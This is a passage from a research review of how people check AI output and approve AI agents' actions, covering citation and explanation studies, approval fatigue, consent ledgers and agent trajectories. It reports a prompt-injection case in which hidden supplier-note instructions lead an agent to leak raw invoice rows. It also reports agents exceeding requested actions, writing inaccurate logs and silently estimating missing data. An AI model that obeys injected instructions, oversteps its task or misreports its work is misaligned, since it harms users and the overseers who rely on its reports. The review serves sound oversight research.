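| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% | 0.1 |

Some values are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its correct ones. Links made people accept fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, so they did more than make people suspicious. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer.

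People opened a link only 26% of the time when they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer only 37% of the time after opening a link, compared with 24% when they left the links closed and 19.5% when there were no links.

Critics of citations object that a link reassures readers who never open it, and the experiment partly supports them. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people who saw links were more confident in their own final answer than people who didn't (5.43 versus 4.92 out of 7). They were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made the AI more credible.

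This reassurance did not make people accept more wrong answers overall, and those who ignored the links did no worse than people who had none. But participants chose whether to click, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an unopened link. The links also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so the experiment didn't test bad links. An unopened link to an irrelevant page looks just as reassuring as a good one, and Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and others that found frequent unsupported statements and inaccurate citations in popular AI search engines.

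Outside experiments, people may click even less. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The figure is approximate because Pew reran the searches weeks later to see which ones produced a summary, and recorded at most three links from each. Someone looking up a fact also has less reason to check it than someone approving a report. At the other extreme, participants in a smaller study by Kim and colleagues clicked on sources 64% of the time, but they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher.

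### Putting the passage on the screen

An interface can display the source passage itself so that readers don't have to click. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some groups saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia by software, and some saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which judged 78% of the claims correctly. One group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly.

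| Shown with the claim | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People judged claims about as accurately with passages (73%) as with an explanation (74%). When the explanation was wrong, 65% of people's judgements followed it, whereas people who saw only the passages gave the same wrong answer 46% of the time. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for an explanation.

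Showing people the passages along with the explanation did not significantly improve on showing the explanation alone, although they spent as long as people who saw only the passages. Evidence may therefore help less once the AI has given its verdict. The groups were small, ChatGPT was much weaker at the time, and the passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

A report's text already gives the AI's view, so the interface can't hide that view as it could when a reviewer judges a single claim. It can, however, quote the relevant sentence from the source next to each claim instead of adding an explanation of why the claim is right. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and the reviewer can then decide whether it supports the claim. In the owner's letter, the quoted trial figures would help a reviewer catch the error in "reduces" more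 than a fluent paragraph about the benefits of free delivery would.

### Showing contradictions

When Si and colleagues' participants overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

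Most people who were shown the contradiction still accepted the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions. An interface could also ask the model the same question several times and show where its answers are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that showing such inconsistencies can reduce overreliance.

Si and colleagues deliberately created disagreement by showing people explanations both for and against a claim. People followed fewer wrong verdicts than they did with a single explanation, but they also judged fewer claims correctly when the single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could write a persuasive argument for a false claim, even inventing a fact to support it. Reviewers who compare repeated answers, such as TiCoder's candidate programs, will see no disagreement when all the answers contain the same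 mistake.

### Finding what is missing

Quoted passages can't reveal an omission, because the interface attaches them to claims that are in the generated text. To find what is missing, software has to list the source's points and look for each one in the generated text. Belem and colleagues used a similar step to compare whole documents, having a model match each finding in a scientific abstract with its counterpart in the summary, if there was one. An interface could show the reviewer the unmatched findings. The researchers had not yet fully checked the matching against human judgement, and they didn't test it as a review aid.

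A simple count may be enough to check a document that should keep everything. If a ledger has 214 entries before an edit and 213 afterwards, the software can show the missing one. A summary is harder to check because it is supposed to leave things out, so most of the points missing from it will be deliberate omissions. The list of points missing from the owner's letter might include the shop's opening hours, its courier's name and the sale during the trial. The owner would have to recognise that the lender needs to know about the sale, and the sale wouldn't be on the list if nobody had recorded it.

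## The case for approving an agent's consequences instead of its steps

An agent may delete files, send messages or spend money halfway through a task, so reviewing its work at the end, as one would review a letter before sending it, can be too late. Many agents ask a person for permission before such actions, usually by describing the next step, such as running a certain command. Some security researchers and interface designers want people to approve the consequences instead, such as which files will be deleted or who will receive what information. They think people approve harmful actions because each step looks harmless on its own, and because agents ask so often that people stop reading the requests.

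### What a reviewer of an agent's work sees

An agent's work can reach the reviewer in four forms, and each leaves something to work out:

| Display | What it shows | What the reviewer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The next command or action | What it will change, and whether earlier steps make it wrong |
| Plan | What the agent intends to do | Whether the agent will keep to it |
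| File diff | Changed lines in the project's files | What the agent did elsewhere, such as sending a message |
| Log | Every step in order | Which steps matter |

Fifteen of the 21 real-world agent systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) ask for approval while the agent runs. In a survey of 115 software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 73.9% said they review the agent's changes themselves and 67.0% said they check its log or reasoning.

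Even an expert may be unable to tell from a command what it will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever `setup.py` contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to build a program with `cargo build`, a routine command. If one of the program's components is malicious, the build may also copy the private key the user needs to log in to other computers, but the approval prompt would look the same as for a safe build.

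### When a harmless step completes a forbidden task

Sometimes a permission prompt describes an action fully and the reviewer still can't see what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to email `report.csv` to the auditor.

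The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The action is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. A system that ties approval to the exact action would still send the wrong file. The full log would include the step that copied the rows, but the reviewer would have to find that step and connect it to the attachment and the original restriction.

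### Approval fatigue

Anthropic makes a coding agent called Claude Code. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, people had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt had not shown what the command would do. People chose to post these reports, so the counts don't measure how often approval fails. Most of the cases also had other causes. Weaknesses in the software around the agent contributed to 218 reports and the model's own mistakes to 168.

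Many people say they don't read permission prompts carefully. Before an experiment on these prompts in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), only three of the 16 participants said they usually read them carefully, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to make them go away. A larger share reported reading carefully in Salerno and colleagues' bigger survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

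Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, but so could testers who click through prompts quickly and therefore reach 50 sooner.

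Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own files, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so d′ can't be calculated.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that people engage more when deciding on a whole task than on a single command. It doesn't show that they are better at finding errors in plans, because they may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach.

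### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for cases like the auditor's. Software outside the agent records what the agent actually does and keeps a history for every file. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the history of everything that went into it:

history of new file ⊇ history of input 1 ∪ history of input 2 ∪ …

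The symbol ⊇ means "includes at least", so a sensitive source stays in the record even when the agent renames or combines files. But legitimate totals also come from the raw rows, so the software has to account for how the agent produced the file, because the agent may add up the rows but not copy them.

When the agent asks to send `report.csv`, the screen shows the user's restriction verbatim, along with the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it displays a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It highlights the earlier steps this statement is based on, which the reviewer can open. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

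The researchers tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each person used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, six of which broke the user's restrictions, for 960 decisions in all. The d′ values below are calculated from the pooled rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
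| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

People became stricter as the screens grew more detailed, but strictness explains less than half of the improvement. A reviewer with the first group's sensitivity who rejected 14.2% of safe requests would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones, while people with the ledger caught 76%. The d′ values are rough. Each could easily be off by 0.2, because only 20 people used each interface.

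Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether organising those facts around the consequence helps. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people with the ledger approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often, which includes zero, so the experiment can't establish that the ledger was better.

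The errors also fit the theory imperfectly. If the ledger works by connecting earlier steps to the current one, it should help most when the violation depends on those steps. People approved 22 of 80 such requests with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log, a difference of about nine percentage points. But the difference was nearly as large, about eight points, for requests that were visibly wrong by themselves, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient (7 of 40 with the ledger and 10 of 40 with the log). When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

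The statements participants read were correct. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software identified 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 safe actions, a d′ of about 3. People did far worse with all four screens, though the cases were different and the researchers had scripted them. Hossain and colleagues conclude that software should block the violations it can identify and refer only the uncertain cases to a person.

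The software also needs a complete record of what the agent did. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it identified 69 with a full record but only 51 with a partial one. A reviewer might then read a clear, reassuring statement that was wrong. Hossain and colleagues did not test how people respond to wrong statements, but they cite an interface for agent logs that helped people find errors faster and also made them falsely confident.

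The ledger can only compare an action with a restriction that somebody has stated. Tracking where files came from would not catch the wrong comparison sign in the online shop's delivery rule.

### Showing where a change fits in the program

The ledger shows the history of one action. A person who approves an agent's changes for months also needs to understand the program those changes add up to. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested an editor that shows the program as a graph beside the chat with the agent. Each box represents something the software does, such as tracking a budget, and labelled arrows show how the boxes work together. A language model draws the graph, with a target of at most eight boxes, and updates it after each change. A blue ring marks the boxes the agent has just altered.

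In the shop's program, the owner might see a ring around "delivery charges" with an arrow to "refunds", and remember to ask whether a refund should include the delivery fee. The graph would not show that the new rule has the wrong sign.

Sixteen developers used a coding agent for three tasks, each building on the last. Eight had the graph and eight had only the chat. Everyone's program passed all the tests in time. Afterwards, the graph group scored a median of 6.0 out of 16 on questions about the features they had asked the agent to build, and the chat group 5.5. Each group earned 44 points in total, but the graph group earned 37 of them by explaining how parts of the program fit together, compared with 27 for the chat group. The chat group did better at saying where code was.

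The clearest difference was in pace. The typical developer without the graph took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 0.4 minutes longer for the typical developer with it. Chou and colleagues suggest that the graph helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. This finding should be tested again, because each group had eight people and there were many measures to choose from.

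Developers used the graph mostly to explore. They sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat, and some said they would want diffs or their own tests to check the work. All eight developers admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The researchers propose using the graph in code review, but they did not test it there or plant any errors for people to find.

### Adding the agent's log to code review

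The log of an agent's work, called its trajectory, shows things the finished diff doesn't: what the agent assumed, which attempts failed and what it tested. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the trajectory helps a reviewer find faults. The reviewers were AI models, not people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 339 changes written by three coding agents.

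In one of these changes, the agent was extending a library that converts raw data into a program's own objects and lets programmers supply their own conversion functions. The agent wrote in its log that its new code would still use those functions. The AI reviewer tested this claim by supplying a function that always produced the value 999. The new code returned 1, so it was ignoring the function. Nothing had crashed, and 1 looked like a reasonable result.

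To score the reviews, the researchers had a model compare each change with a correct version and list the problems, 882 in all. The table shows the share of these problems that reviewers found, averaged over six combinations of coding model and review software.

| What the AI reviewer used | Listed problems found |
|---|---|
| Diff and program only | 23.0% |
| Full trajectory as well | 25.9% |
| Only the messages from the trajectory | 29.0% |
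| Questions drawn from the trajectory, each linked to its evidence | 30.4% |

The full trajectory helped in only four of the six combinations, and the reviewers read about a tenth of it. They did better when they first turned it into a short list of questions, each with a place in the code to check. Leaving out the commands and their results worked almost as well, perhaps because what remained was short enough to read.

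Part of the gain may come from the user's request, which appears at the start of the trajectory, rather than from the record of the agent's work. Reviewers who had only the diff and the program weren't given the request, so they had to find faults without being told what the user wanted. The scores also don't count false alarms. We therefore don't know how much the trajectory itself helped these models, and the experiment can't show whether people would read a trajectory more thoroughly.

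### Asking less often

Better evidence takes longer to read, so designers also try to reduce the number of approval requests. One crude method is the "Always Allow" button. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent asks to search a sales folder for prices and the user clicks "Always Allow". The permission applies to every use of the search tool, so the agent can later search all of the user's files without asking.

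A scoped permission covers only actions within a boundary the user has agreed to. ConLeash, a system by Li and colleagues, offers choices such as "this file only" or "anything in this folder". It allows later actions within that boundary and asks again when the agent tries to cross it. In an experiment with 16 people, participants chose a scoped "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary button. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions because an earlier permission covered them. Participants could also write rules in plain language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone, and the software enforced 45 of the 48 they wrote. The main results show which options people chose and preferred, but not whether they refused the right requests when the agent crossed a boundary.

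Zhong and colleagues leave most of the user's decisions until the agent has finished its work. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's file changes in a separate layer. The user then sees which files the agent added, altered or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. YoloFS interrupts only for access that can't be undone or that the user has restricted, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. A script gave the responses, so the test measured how often the system prompted the user, not how well people answered.

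The agent also sees the list of changes after each command and can undo them. In 11 tasks, an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them, but in the other three it thought the damage was part of the job. In one of those three, the command copied a program's source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals. YoloFS held those changes back so the user could still reject them, but a user who trusted the agent might make the same mistake. Holding back changes also works only for files, so it can't undo an email that someone has already read.

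### Whether the remaining prompts get more attention

Reducing the number of prompts helps only if the important ones remain, and software has to select them. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of plainly dangerous commands in the company's own experiment. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real working sessions through the same check, it allowed 285 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously authorised. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and the check allowed it because deleting a local file is a common operation. The check flags commands that are dangerous in themselves, whereas ConLeash flags departures from earlier permissions, so the two would prompt the user about different actions.

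Even a good selection of steps to review may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let routine actions through and asked about the rest. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

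| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Approved when asked about an unrequested action | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The AI model asked about all seven unrequested actions and allowed eight of the 11 necessary ones without asking, so most of the remaining prompts were important. People still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions, slightly more than people who had to answer every prompt did.

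The rules protected people least. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules than when each action needed approval, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so because the person approved them when asked. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected already, but the experiment can't confirm this. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, so assignment to it was not fully random.

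Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that answered every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Approvals to read private messages are harder to explain that way, but 12 of the 34 people asked in that group gave them, as did 17 of the 23 asked in the group with rules.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. Hossain and colleagues' second interface also gave the exact details, and people using it approved 43.3% of unsafe requests. People did better when the screen also showed the user's restrictions and the agent's earlier steps. Neither experiment combined this added information with fewer prompts.

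## Whether easier review improves verdicts or only confidence

Marked lines, worked examples, quoted sources and statements of an action's consequences are all meant to make checking easier. Researchers disagree about whether they improve people's verdicts. Some think people skip checks because checking takes effort, so they will check more when it takes less. Others think people can mistake a clear, tidy display for a sign that the checking is already done, and so approve the same errors with more confidence.

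In the online shop case, a reviewer can read a test result for an order of exactly 50 euros as quickly as a one-line summary of the change, but only the test result shows that the comparison sign is wrong.

### Weighing the effort of checking

Vasconcelos, who also led the experiment on highlighting Codex's code, set out the case for cheap checking in an earlier paper. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer, check it or do the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but fails whenever the AI is wrong. Roughly, a person will check when:

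value of a right answer × gain in the chance of getting it > effort of checking

An explanation therefore helps only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the explanation gives people no new reason to check.

The researchers tested this with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some versions, the AI's route was drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

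| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Drew the route on small or medium mazes | No detectable change |
| Drew the route on large mazes | Fell |
| Gave the route in words, such as "left, up, right" | No detectable change |
| Turned the drawn route blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to 0%, among 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Fell |

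The effect disappeared on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, and with written directions, which they had to trace step by step. The researchers had expected the drawn route to help on medium mazes too, and suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. On large mazes overall accuracy also rose, so the drawn route probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. If it had only made them more suspicious, they would have rejected many correct answers, because the AI was usually right.

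In the fifth study, people could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They valued a drawn route more on medium mazes than on small ones, which the researchers take as support for their account. But in the first study, explanations had not detectably reduced overreliance on the AI when the mazes were medium-sized. People may also give up some of their reward for an explanation that makes a task feel easier but doesn't help them catch more errors.

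The mazes were an unusually favourable case because an explanation had a visible fault exactly when it was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues call these explanations "perfect", and don't claim that the result extends to imperfect ones or to open-ended tasks. Code reviewers rarely get an explanation with a visible fault at the point where the code is wrong.

### Explanations that make any answer more convincing

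Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used explanations that had no such built-in test. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

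One group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted phrases supporting the answer.

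These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and the logical arguments too hard to check. This effort account would explain why explanations didn't help, but not why people accepted more wrong answers with them. The explanations must also have been persuasive. For example, a reader can quickly confirm that a highlighted phrase is in a beer review, but the review may end with a complaint that the AI didn't highlight.

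People's opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to its value. On the logic questions, 63% of people found the help useful when it came with expert-written explanations that added a counter-argument whenever the AI was unsure. Among people who saw just the AI's answer and confidence, 45% found it useful, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Unlike the maze studies, this experiment could not measure what an explanation adds to a bare answer, because the comparison group also saw the AI's confidence.

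*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares displays more directly. People checked AI answers against a document unaided, with relevant passages picked out, or with a language model's explanation. Both aids made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy, but those measures alone don't show how the aids changed people's judgments. Compared with people who had only the document, people with passages accepted fewer of the AI's answers, while people with explanations accepted more and were worse at detecting the AI's errors.

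### Three studies of a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to improve the display of an agent's work and measured the effect on both accuracy and confidence. They used Magentic-UI, a program for supervising an AI agent that works in a web browser. The program shows the agent's plan, each action with the agent's reasons, and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

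In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and had estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. In another task, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a restaurant order when the cart contained only two.

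The second study compared three summaries of finished work. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation display gave a short written account of the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. In the shop example, an assumption might be that the 50 euros are counted before any discount voucher is applied.

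| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Reviewers were most accurate with the specification display but also slowest, so the most accurate review was not the easiest.

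Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is evidence that the agent chose a good approach, but the agent may still have made an error in carrying out one step. A flowchart of the shop's change might list the steps "find the delivery code, add the free-delivery rule, run a test". A good programmer would follow the same steps, and the flowchart would look identical if the agent had written `>=`.

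Hiding the process would not solve the problem, because people also used the process to find errors. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. Some people felt lost with the specification display, and participants went back to the full record more often with it than with either of the other displays.

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't tell, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

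When people recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one (Hedges' g = −0.65, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations). Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one (g = 0.18). The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from a drop in false alarms, from two to none.

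Confidence changed in a more worrying way:

| Verdict | Confidence with the old interface, of 7 | Confidence with the new interface, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the old interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one. A team could have used that difference to decide which approvals to check again. With the new interface the difference disappeared, because confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose by more than a point (g = 0.85).

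This is weak evidence that easier review can raise confidence without catching more errors. The 95% interval for the time saved on recognised errors includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes it. The study could have missed a substantial improvement or decline in accuracy. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

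The green ticks, rather than the easier navigation, may have caused the false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to it. They prepared the display by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick.

### Reviewers who knew to expect mistakes

If people miss errors mainly because checking isn't worth the effort, a warning and a reward should help. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals read plain-English accounts of eight AI-written data analyses. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes, offered a bonus to the three best performers, and had everyone restate the AI's method before looking for flaws.

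Participants still missed serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to spot. In one analysis, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it looked for the settings that would maximise sales but considered only values the company had used before. Nobody objected, though a marketing professional could easily think of spending more on advertising than in the past.

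Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 other people. Breaking the account into separate steps made the pricing flaw easier to see, and eight of nine people noticed it. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed it. The alternatives were often too technical for these readers. On four other tasks, people found the most flaws when they had the alternatives, but most of those flaws were not the ones the alternatives pointed to.

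The results for separate steps support the case for easier checking, at least for a flaw anyone could recognise once they saw it. The alternatives gave people more to check with but also more to read. In the first survey, people who expected mistakes and could earn a bonus for finding them still overlooked many, which suggests that motivation has limits too. Because every analysis contained a flaw, the surveys could not measure how often people would wrongly flag a sound one.

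### Whether people can feel how hard they are working

Many designers ask users how much effort an interface takes, but users may not notice all the effort they make. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured the mental workload of 20 students who read six short Java programs, half of them with access to Google's Gemini. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses indicate a higher mental workload.

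Students responded 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI, but their ratings of workload and difficulty did not change significantly. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz after each program, when they could no longer use Gemini. The extra time brought no measurable gain in understanding. Quiz scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it. Scores were so high that the quiz could have missed a benefit on harder programs.

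Careful checking takes effort, so more mental work isn't necessarily bad in a review. But White and colleagues found that students put that effort into different things. Most used Gemini for an overview and then read the code, checking harder parts against their own understanding. About a quarter mostly read Gemini's explanation instead. One said they "missed a lot of vital information" that the code would have given them.

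An interface can also reduce effort on each task while the work becomes more tiring over time. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of a paper by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang, describes an experiment in which 60 people completed three Python tasks. They worked either without AI or with the same AI model, used through editor suggestions, a chat or structured prompts. AI help lowered workload, saved time and improved correctness, but stress and fatigue still rose from task to task.

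Fan and colleagues combined failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between activities into a measure of "verification load". This measure partly accounted for the rise in stress and fatigue. It also varied between the interfaces, although they used the same model. It probably reflects difficulty as well as checking, because someone struggling to write a program will also have failed runs and long pauses.

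The setting affects people's ratings too. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), developers solving set programming problems reported less workload with GitHub Copilot than without it. But when developers recorded 445 tasks from their own work, they rated the 120 that involved AI as more demanding than the rest, possibly because they had turned to AI for harder tasks.

Warnings can also change what people do without measurably changing what they notice. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment on manipulative chatbots, people who were warned during the conversation followed fewer of the manipulative recommendations, but they did not flag significantly more manipulative messages or report significantly more awareness of them. Judged by a survey alone, the warnings would have appeared to fail.

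### Changing the display but not the facts

The maze studies are the best evidence that people catch more errors when checking takes little effort. The web-agent study and the experiments with persuasive explanations support the worry that easier review only raises confidence, as does the finding that programmers felt surer of an assertion when its comment left out a condition. These findings can both be right because the studies used different displays. Reviewers can see the error when a route passes through a wall, but not when a green tick marks a requirement the agent didn't meet.

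Most of these experiments changed several things at once. The new Magentic-UI interface, for example, was easier to navigate, but it also added ticks and a list of assumptions. A decisive experiment would give every reviewer the same facts and vary only how the screen presents them. Hossain and colleagues came close by comparing the Cumulative Consent Ledger with a log of the same facts, but their experiment was too small to establish a difference.

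Reviewers would judge a mix of faulty and correct outputs and rate their confidence after each verdict. If the easier display improves judgement, it should raise the hit rate without raising the false alarm rate, and reviewers should become more confident mainly when they are right. If it only reassures them, d′ should stay the same or fall while they become more confident in verdicts that miss errors. Another group could see the easier display with the AI's ticks added, some of them wrong, to separate the effect of a clear layout from that of the AI's verdict.

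The experiment would have to be much larger than the web-agent study, in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 verdicts on faulty outputs with each display. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 54% to 70%, researchers would need about 140 with each display, even if every verdict came from a different person.

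## Whether laboratory gains survive rare errors and heavy workloads

Even an experiment of that size could mislead a team about how an interface will perform in daily work. Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects in a third of their tasks, and Hossain and colleagues made half of their requests unsafe. People in such experiments see errors often and usually finish within about an hour. A programmer at work may review changes every day for years, and most of those changes are fine.

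### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a team reviews 200 changes a week and 2% of them, or four, are faulty. The reviewers have a hit rate of 40%, close to that of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, and a false alarm rate of 5%. In an average week they catch 1.6 faulty changes and approve the other 2.4. They also reject 9.8 of the 196 correct changes, so only about one rejection in seven is justified. If p is the share of changes that are faulty, then:

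justified share of rejections = p × hit rate ÷ (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

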